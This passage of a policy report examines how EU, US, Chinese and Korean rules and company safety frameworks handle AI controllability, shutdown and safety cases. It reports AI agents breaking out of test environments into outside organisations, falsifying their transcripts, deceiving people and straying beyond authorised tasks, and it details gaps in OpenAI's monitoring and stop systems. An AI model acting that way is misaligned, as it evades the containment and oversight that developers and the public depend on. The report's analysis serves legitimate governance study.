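The company then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on its product and registers it in an EU database. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment, the provider checks its own compliance and doesn't need an outside inspector's approval first, though an authority may ask for the file later.

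The threshold in the first row is the hardest entry. The company might let the share of qualified women invited to interview fall at most two percentage points below the share of qualified men. Detecting a gap that small takes thousands of applicants' records, so a small supplier may not be able to test whether its system meets the limit. Nothing in Article 9 establishes that two points is the right limit, either. Discrimination law separately prohibits unfair treatment of applicants, and an employer that breaks it can't use the CE mark as a defence.

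### How committees fill in the law

The EU has long divided product law between legislators, who write broad requirements, and standards bodies, which write the technical detail. For AI, the Commission asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to draft the standards. Their joint committee is made up of experts nominated by national standards bodies, and many of these experts come from technology companies and consultancies. A finished standard becomes *harmonised* once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it then gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

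The recruitment company may ignore the standards and prove its compliance another way, but then it has to persuade the authority that its own reading of "appropriate" is right. Few companies will do this, because if they follow the standards, an authority that objects has to overcome the presumption that they comply.

Four drafts cover most of the ground discussed here:

| Draft | Subject | What the Commission wants from it |
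|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | A way to find and reduce risks to people's health, safety and rights |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12 to 14) | For oversight, measures to build into the system and measures to leave to the deployer |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Ways to measure and declare accuracy, with set levels for particular kinds of system where justified |
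| prEN 18286 | Quality management (Article 17) | Procedures that keep a provider's systems compliant, including after changes |

Small differences in how the oversight standard is drafted can change what kind of rule Article 14 is. It remains a capability precondition if the standard requires providers to test whether recruiters can halt the tool and sets a pass mark. If the standard only requires providers to document how recruiters could halt it, the duty becomes procedural for anyone who relies on the standard. The committee could borrow measurable steps from ISO/IEC's controllability specification, but complying with that specification does not by itself create a presumption of conformity.

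The accuracy draft involves a similar choice. It will probably explain how providers should choose and justify an error rate, because one rate can't sensibly apply to both AI that assesses CVs and AI used in lifts. Stanovsky and colleagues, who cite the Act's 2021 draft, complain that regulators use words like "robust" without specifying what they mean or how to enforce them. The Act leaves those details to the standards, so the complaint will be fair if the standards omit them too. A useful robustness standard could adopt the researchers' method of testing many wordings of the same prompt.

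The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. The first draft to go out for public comment, on quality management, was released in October 2025. That month, CEN and CENELEC shortened their approval procedure to finish the main standards by late 2026. According to the law blog Data Protection Report (2026), the committee still needed time to publish the AI Act standards in July 2026. Until the Commission cites the standards, following a draft gives a provider no presumption of conformity, though it may be good preparation.

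### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

Companies can already get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for an organisation's AI *management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews it uses to run its AI work. An auditor checks, for example, that the recruitment company assesses risks, assigns someone to deal with them, and corrects its procedures when they fail. In the National Academies' terms, the standard is a macro-means rule.

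An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does not certify that a recruitment tool ranks applicants fairly. A company could be certified and still sell a bad product if it followed its procedures and accepted the risk. The standard also lets an organisation assess risks against its own objectives, while Article 9 of the EU AI Act is about risks to other people. The standard therefore does not by itself give a presumption of conformity with the Act, and the European committee wrote a separate quality-management draft.

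Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. In summer 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. A customer who took the certificate as proof that the models were contained would have been mistaken. But the break-ins don't show that the certificate is worthless, since nobody knows what would have happened without the procedures behind it.

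### Large general-purpose models

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware adequately secure. The security duty requires providers to have a capability in place beforehand, while the other duties are mostly procedural. The article does not require anyone to be able to predict, interpret or stop the model.

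The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details in its Safety and Security chapter. Providers may sign it or show compliance in another way. The omnibus states that such codes do not give a presumption of conformity, so a signatory gets less legal protection than a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard.

Under the code, the provider decides what risk is acceptable. For cyberattacks, it might go through these steps:

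1. *Define.* The provider sets measurable risk tiers, based at least on what the model can do. In tier 1 it finds known flaws in software, in tier 2 it breaks into a small firm's network unaided, and in tier 3 it breaks into a well-defended one. The model must not yet have reached at least one of the tiers.
2. *Measure.* Testers find that the model has reached tier 2 but not tier 3. The provider adds a safety margin, because the tests may have missed some ability and the safeguards may fail.
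3. *Justify.* The provider explains why the risk is acceptable with its safeguards in place, and which foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. It normally also brings in independent evaluators.
4. *Report.* It sends this reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, in a Model Report by the time it releases the model, and updates the report when circumstances change.

If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on sale. This duty formally concerns outcomes, but the regulated company proposes how much risk is acceptable, so two providers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The company's justification works like a safety case and needs outside critics for the same reason.

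The code mentions interpretability only as an option. Its examples of safety measures include filtering training data, training a model to refuse requests, and emerging methods such as making written reasoning transparent. A provider can choose among them if the overall risk is acceptable.

### The timetable after the omnibus

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions |
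| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for listed uses, such as recruitment (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

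The Commission first proposed to tie the high-risk dates to the standards. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the requirements would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and the member states kept only the final dates. If the committee is late again, the recruitment company must still comply in December 2027 and would have to defend its own reading of "appropriate".

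The high-risk requirements don't apply to a system that is on the market before the deadline unless its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit in time also exempts later units of the same model. The recruitment company could launch in November 2027 and keep selling an unchanged tool without the file described above. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030. AI companies update their products often, so the exemption may matter less than it would for lifts, but it gives them a reason to avoid redesigns, including ones that would make a system safer.

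### Enforcement so far

Articles 9 to 15 don't apply yet, so nobody has enforced them. National preparations are behind schedule. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, inspect the models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the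 AI Office's first requests for information*.

The first real test concerns the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face and other organisations last summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The Office's questions to leading providers cover outside evaluation, monitoring of use, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape. That last question is about controllability, although Article 55 doesn't use the word.

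Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission said it had only sent information requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a good defence. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers say this exclusion covers the incidents. However, Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, and people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment. The lawyers' reading seems strong if the model was never on sale, but much weaker if customers could already use it.

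The Commission has to prove that the provider's risk assessment, mitigation or security was inadequate, because an agent hacking somebody is not in itself a breach of Article 55.

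## What have laws in the United States and Asia required?

American laws on frontier models mostly require procedures. California and New York make the largest developers publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. Neither state requires an off switch or forbids the release of a model that is too dangerous. California's legislature passed a bill with both rules in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed the ban on release in 2025 and later repealed it. Chinese and South Korean rules refer more directly to control and explanation, but rarely specify how much of either is enough.

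### What SB 1047 would have required

California's Senate Bill 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), combined all three kinds of rule:

| Clause | Kind of rule |
|---|---|
| Before training starts, be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly | Capability precondition |
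| Take reasonable care that people can trace the model's actions, and critical harms from them, back to the model | Capability precondition, weakened to a duty of care |
| Do not release the model, or use it commercially, if there is an unreasonable risk that it will cause or materially enable critical harm | Outcome duty |
| Write and publish a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Procedural duties |

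"Critical harm" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and every modified version that the developer controlled. The bill required developers to be able to do this "promptly", but it set no specific time limit and prescribed no test, although the time a system takes to halt is relatively easy to measure. Developers had to write down when they would use the switch and consider whether using it could disrupt something like a power grid. Companies that rented out large computing clusters also needed a switch for customers who used enough computing power to train a covered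 model.

A developer without a working switch would have broken the law as soon as training began. But the attorney general could have sought a civil penalty only if the breach caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Otherwise the main remedy would have been a court order to comply. The penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For any model that cost over $100 million in computing, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been more than $10 million.

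### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Earlier versions of the bill required more evidence from developers. In one version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a new state office would have reviewed developers' annual certifications. Opponents complained that developers would have to prove that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, which researchers at Caltech called "virtually impossible". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* replies that the bill required only "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The final amendment replaced that phrase with "reasonable care", and Brookings thinks the misreading probably contributed to the change.

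The change matters because a developer could show that it had behaved with care even if its evidence gave little assurance. Suppose three companies each ask their model for help making a nerve agent, get 50 refusals in 50 trials, and then stop. Even if the trials are independent, those results show only that each model complies less than about 6% of the time, which gives none of the companies much assurance. But each could defend its care by citing the other two companies' testing, because the bill required courts to consider how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of similar developers. That comparison was not conclusive, so a court could still have found all three careless.

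The commentator thezvi stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that the new standard would not require anyone to prove anything or prevent every harm. This is true of the duty of care. But the bill kept its ban on release at unreasonable risk, which applied however careful the developer had been. The attorney general would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable, which is hard to do for a catastrophe that has never happened.

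Brookings is right that the opponents exaggerated, but they had noticed that tests alone can't provide much assurance about very rare disasters. A strict reading of "reasonable assurance" would therefore have required some other argument for safety.

### Downloadable models

The shutdown requirement did not cover copies of a model on other people's computers, although it worried developers who publish their models' weights. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

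The outcome duty was the greater threat to downloadable models. It covered the risk from "derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies that other people had retrained with limited computing power, so a developer had to consider what would happen after someone else removed the safeguards. If a model could help build a biological weapon once someone retrained it not to refuse, publishing its weights might itself create an unreasonable risk. A company that offered the same model only through its own website could keep the safeguards in place and cut off users who misused it.

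This would not have banned open models in general. Most were too small or too cheap for the bill to cover, and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. The off switch requirement got more attention than its effect justified, and another rule could have restricted downloads more, even though it never mentioned them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, and warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

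### What California and New York enacted

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. They must also follow it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

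The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) was initially closer to SB 1047. The version both chambers first passed prohibited deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A 2026 amendment replaced the whole text with one modelled on California's law. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

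| | SB 1047 | RAISE as first passed | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut down | Before training | No | No | No |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
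| Harm threshold | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million | 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status | Vetoed 2024 | Replaced 2026 | In force | In force from January 2027 |

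California's deadlines in the table come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), whose figures for New York predate the amendment. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amendment also removed an annual audit requirement, but the bill the legislature passed in 2025 had no such requirement.

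Under both laws, a developer writes its own rules and the state can fine it for breaking them. The amended RAISE Act requires a framework to describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and handles the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use. It doesn't require any particular threshold or degree of control. For example, a company that misses one monthly test of its off switch may have broken the law, but only if it had promised to run those tests.

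Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes a similar complaint. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, preferred the original RAISE Act because it required reasonable protections and would have let the state take action against a company that failed to provide them. The complaint is fair, though published plans let outsiders see which companies promise little.

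One section of the amended RAISE Act resembles a licence. From January, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement only has to identify the company, its owners and its contacts, so a developer could meet this requirement even if nobody could stop its model.

### When does a loss of control count?

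California's legislators also narrowed what developers must report. Some kinds of incident now count only if they result in harm, according to an analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly. Under both state laws, for instance, a developer must report losing control of a model if somebody dies or is injured.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so California's law would probably have required a report only if a model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception has to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if a test was designed to provoke it. The agents had falsified some of their transcripts, so OpenAI might have had to report the incident, but not simply because the agents had escaped.

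Waiting for an injury is a poor way to learn about controllability, because the regulator misses the warning from an escape that hurts nobody.

### Federal orders and voluntary promises

No federal law requires a frontier model to be tested or shown to be controllable before release. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to report safety test results. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

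The White House has since relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Their companies are to have internal controls, oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. No law obliges the companies to follow these procedures. A new federal task force is due to assess AI's risks and opportunities early next year, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

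States have gone further. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set up systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register auditors, though certifying evaluators does not by itself require developers to pass an evaluation. Florida has tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If it succeeds, OpenAI will face something like a capability precondition, although not one set by legislation.

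### Two federal bills

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would require testing before release. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* explains that nobody could deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer took part in a federal testing programme and handed over whatever the testers requested, including code and weights. The penalty for breaking this rule would be at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* adds that the ban would cover open-source releases and that the Department of Energy would run the tests. On these accounts, the duty is procedural, because developers would not have to pass the tests to release a model. Even so, the results might shame a company into holding a model back.

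The *FRONTIER Act*, which a bipartisan group introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, comes closer to regulating the outcome. It calls for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The definition sets no upper limit on risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people, so the expected loss is ten lives. If its medical uses are expected to save 500 lives, it could pass, even though 1% is ten times the limit that Clymer and colleagues offered as an example for safety cases. The estimates of lives lost and saved would both be guesses, and the model may endanger people who don't benefit from it.

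The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. The organisation would report on the developer at least every six months and cover models used only internally. It would lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of the acceptable level, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. The bill in effect makes these organisations responsible for outcomes. That should discourage lenient inspections, but it could also deter organisations from doing the work, since they can't observe the chance of a catastrophe any better than anyone else.

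The bill treats any loss of control as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, interprets this as covering every model that breaks out of its test environment, and calls for the bill to define "loss of control" so that companies can't argue otherwise. The post also points out two weaknesses in enforcement. The office receiving the reports could not demand documents, and only the verification organisations, which would serve about five companies, would have to refer imminent dangers to it.

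The bill would let the Department of Commerce suspend a model for 45 days, and then for renewable 90-day periods, if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order is useful only if the developer can stop the model. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

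The act would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, including those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. As of mid-September, neither the act nor any of the 11 AI bills that Saxena (2026) counted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* had reached the House floor. Bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January will lapse. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will then decide which ones to reintroduce.

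### China: controllability in the guidance, test scores in the filings

China's AI Safety Governance Framework calls for interpretability more plainly than any American law. In the first version, published in September 2024, a national standards committee urged developers to keep improving the explainability and predictability of their systems, and to explain clearly the systems' internal structure and reasoning. No developer can fully explain a frontier model in this way, but the framework is guidance with no penalties, so it serves as an aspiration. A third version came out in September 2026, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026).

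Under trial measures in force in China since December 2023, universities, companies and other bodies whose research raises sensitive ethical questions must have an ethics committee approve a project before it starts. Some projects, including the development of highly autonomous decision systems for uses that put safety or health at risk, also need a second review by outside experts. Under a draft on AI ethics that the industry ministry published in August 2025, committees would examine, among other things, whether a system is controllable and explainable.

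On paper, this rule requires a capability in advance, at an even earlier stage than SB 1047 required an off switch. In practice, its strictness depends on the committee, which usually belongs to the organisation that wants to do the research. The draft set no pass mark, so one committee might demand 3,000 successful halts while another might accept a short written statement that engineers can turn the system off.

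China's rules for chatbots are more concrete. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. A technical document from February 2024 sets pass marks for the assessment. A company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse.

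A regulator can verify these numbers, but not whether a model is "controllable". The test mostly covers forbidden content, including political content, and a model could pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, so it provides almost no evidence about rare catastrophes. It does show that a government willing to choose a number can make a measured property a condition of release for general-purpose models.

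### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which is binding, has applied since 22 January 2026. Developers of the most powerful systems must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor for safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. The government identifies these systems partly by a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The duties are procedural, much like those in California.

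The act has further rules for "high-impact" AI, such as systems that decide on loans or job applications. A bank in Seoul that uses one must arrange for people to supervise it. It must also have a plan for explaining the system's results and the main criteria behind them, as far as this is technically feasible. Because of that qualification, the duty is much easier to meet with an opaque neural network, for which the bank can say that a full explanation isn't feasible, than with a simple scorecard, for which it has to explain every refusal.

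The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

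## What do AI companies' own safety policies promise?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all promise to add safeguards when their models become able to do certain dangerous things. Their promises about outcomes are weaker. OpenAI promises to make the risks small enough but decides for itself what that means, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop if its safeguards fall behind. OpenAI did pause training twice in 2026 and hold back a model that failed tests of whether it behaves as intended, though outsiders can confirm only part of this.

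### How a threshold triggers safeguards

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the common form of these policies. A developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance, commits to specific safeguards for each, and prepares to pause development or release if the safeguards aren't ready.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". At Critical, it must also minimise them during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

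Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached it for cyberattacks, and *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to protect the outside world from its own research computers, so it required its strictest security for all work on Astra. Much of that work stopped until engineers could move it to safer systems.

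When a model reaches a threshold, the company must do more before continuing, but the model isn't banned. OpenAI's framework uses the word "sufficiently" without defining it numerically.

### The three policies compared

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. The September 2025 version requires a safety case review before the public release of a model that reaches one. It also requires a review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

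Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, is the newest of the three texts. It lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and recommendations for the whole industry in another.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome promise | None that is unconditional. It recommends that developers show users won't become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Risks reduced to a manageable level |
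| Capability precondition | Filters against weapons requests at least as robust as its first ones | Adequate safeguards before release, or during development at Critical | Protection against theft of the model, matched to the threshold |
| Procedural duty | Risk reports and a public safety roadmap | Recommendation, decision and board oversight | Safety case review |

Anthropic expects to keep meeting the recommended standard for less advanced chemical and biological weapons, but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

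Anthropic promises to assess its models' behaviour systematically, making meaningful use of interpretability, by the time they could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. This promise is procedural, so Anthropic could keep it even if the interpretability tools revealed very little.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, was much firmer. It defined AI Safety Levels, which set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original clause, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

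Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gives two reasons in the current text, and the main one is competition. It argues that the danger to the public depends on every developer, so if one stops while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. Anthropic therefore says of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still commits to following them where it is confident that its main competitors are doing so too.

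Whether a lone pause would backfire depends on how rivals respond. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic's poorly protected model would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rivals' models have a combined 2% chance. If rivals carry on as before, a pause cuts the total risk from about 3% to 2%. It makes things worse only if it pushes the rivals' risk above about 3%, perhaps because they lose the benefit of Anthropic's research. The argument against pausing alone is stronger if rivals already sell something equally dangerous, since a would-be attacker can use their models instead. It is weak if Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, because its model would then introduce a danger that theirs don't yet pose.

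The second reason Anthropic gives is that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. The new policy therefore replaces the fixed safety levels with a requirement for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, which is close to a safety case. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. It would like third parties to judge these arguments for all frontier developers, probably under national regulation.

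For now, Anthropic mainly judges for itself whether a model's benefits justify its risks. It explains its judgment in risk reports, which it aims to have independent experts review. Its roadmap sets goals that it calls ambitious but says are not "hard commitments".

### The critics' case

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic can't.

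Anthropic always intended to revise the policy and committed to regular updates in the original version. But it concedes in the new text that the situation it fears, where a careful company stops while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to keep it. If a company can do this whenever a promise looks likely to become hard to keep, the public can't rely much on its promises.

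A further objection is that one company's looser commitments can affect other companies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster race then encourages companies to loosen their commitments again. OpenAI has a similar escape clause, which allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. If each company's promise depends on the others keeping theirs, a single company breaking its promise could free all the others from theirs.

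Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks the policy was inadequate from the start. She argues that Anthropic focused on future catastrophes and neglected present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Restoring the pause would not address her objection, because the thresholds that would trigger it don't cover those harms.

In November the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cite the February change. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven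 Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They probably signed for different reasons, so the count is better evidence of lost trust than of how dangerous Anthropic's models are.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers a model from training to public release, on 18 November 2026. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, and OpenAI had admitted that its rules needed replacing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered the original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

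As 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage:

| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in sealed-off systems without internet access | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | The model's own good behaviour, filters and monitoring |
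| Public release | Customers | The model's own good behaviour, filters and investigation of misuse |

OpenAI doesn't trust a model to behave well during training, so it relies on containment. Before staff can use the model outside containment, it must pass tests of its behaviour and of how easily people can monitor it. Some tests replay records of earlier programming work to see what the model does. For its most capable models, OpenAI also brings in outside testers before public release.

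These are capability preconditions, because a model that fails them does not advance. They apply earlier than most laws do. One reason OpenAI gives for being strict during research is scale. It once had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, and nobody can read everything that so many agents do.

Safety cases are at an earlier stage. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. Starting safety cases during training addresses one of the main criticisms of them, that developers write them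 for finished models. But while full safety cases remain an aspiration, a poor one gives nobody grounds to stop a run.

### What the 35 seconds measure

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any model running on the company's research computers. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system stops the model from outside, so it doesn't need the model's cooperation or a stop function in the researchers' own programs. If Control Room fails, the models stop too.

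This is an unusually clear promise about controllability, and a tester could check it with a stopwatch. But the clock starts late. An incident on 20 September shows how much can happen first. An agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the sequence:

1. About 12 minutes after the first successful question, the monitoring system raised an alert.
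2. Three minutes later, a member of staff acknowledged it.
3. The run should have stopped automatically, but did not.
4. About two and a half hours after the alert, staff stopped it by hand.

OpenAI had announced a stricter standard a month earlier. Under its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule covered this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed. A faster switch would have shortened only any part of the delay that came after someone decided to use it.

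OpenAI now has its monitors stop a run automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop failed in September, so it needs regular testing.

The measurement may also end too early, since a program that the agent has already started could keep running after the model's output stops. If 10,000 agents each took one action every five seconds, they would take 70,000 actions in the 35 seconds before the halt. 日本時事新聞 reports that the delay comes from how the system stores its permission checks, and that OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

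### When OpenAI applied its conditions

In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences. It also delayed its largest planned run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. After the September incident it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, added two independent barriers to the network, and gave up training the model involved.

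In late September, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

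The shelved model is a better example of a precondition than the pauses, which followed incidents. A test kept the finished model off the market before any customer could use it. OpenAI gave up a month or more of sales, so the condition did constrain it. But outsiders don't know the pass mark, so they can't tell how badly the model failed or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard if a rival were about to overtake it.

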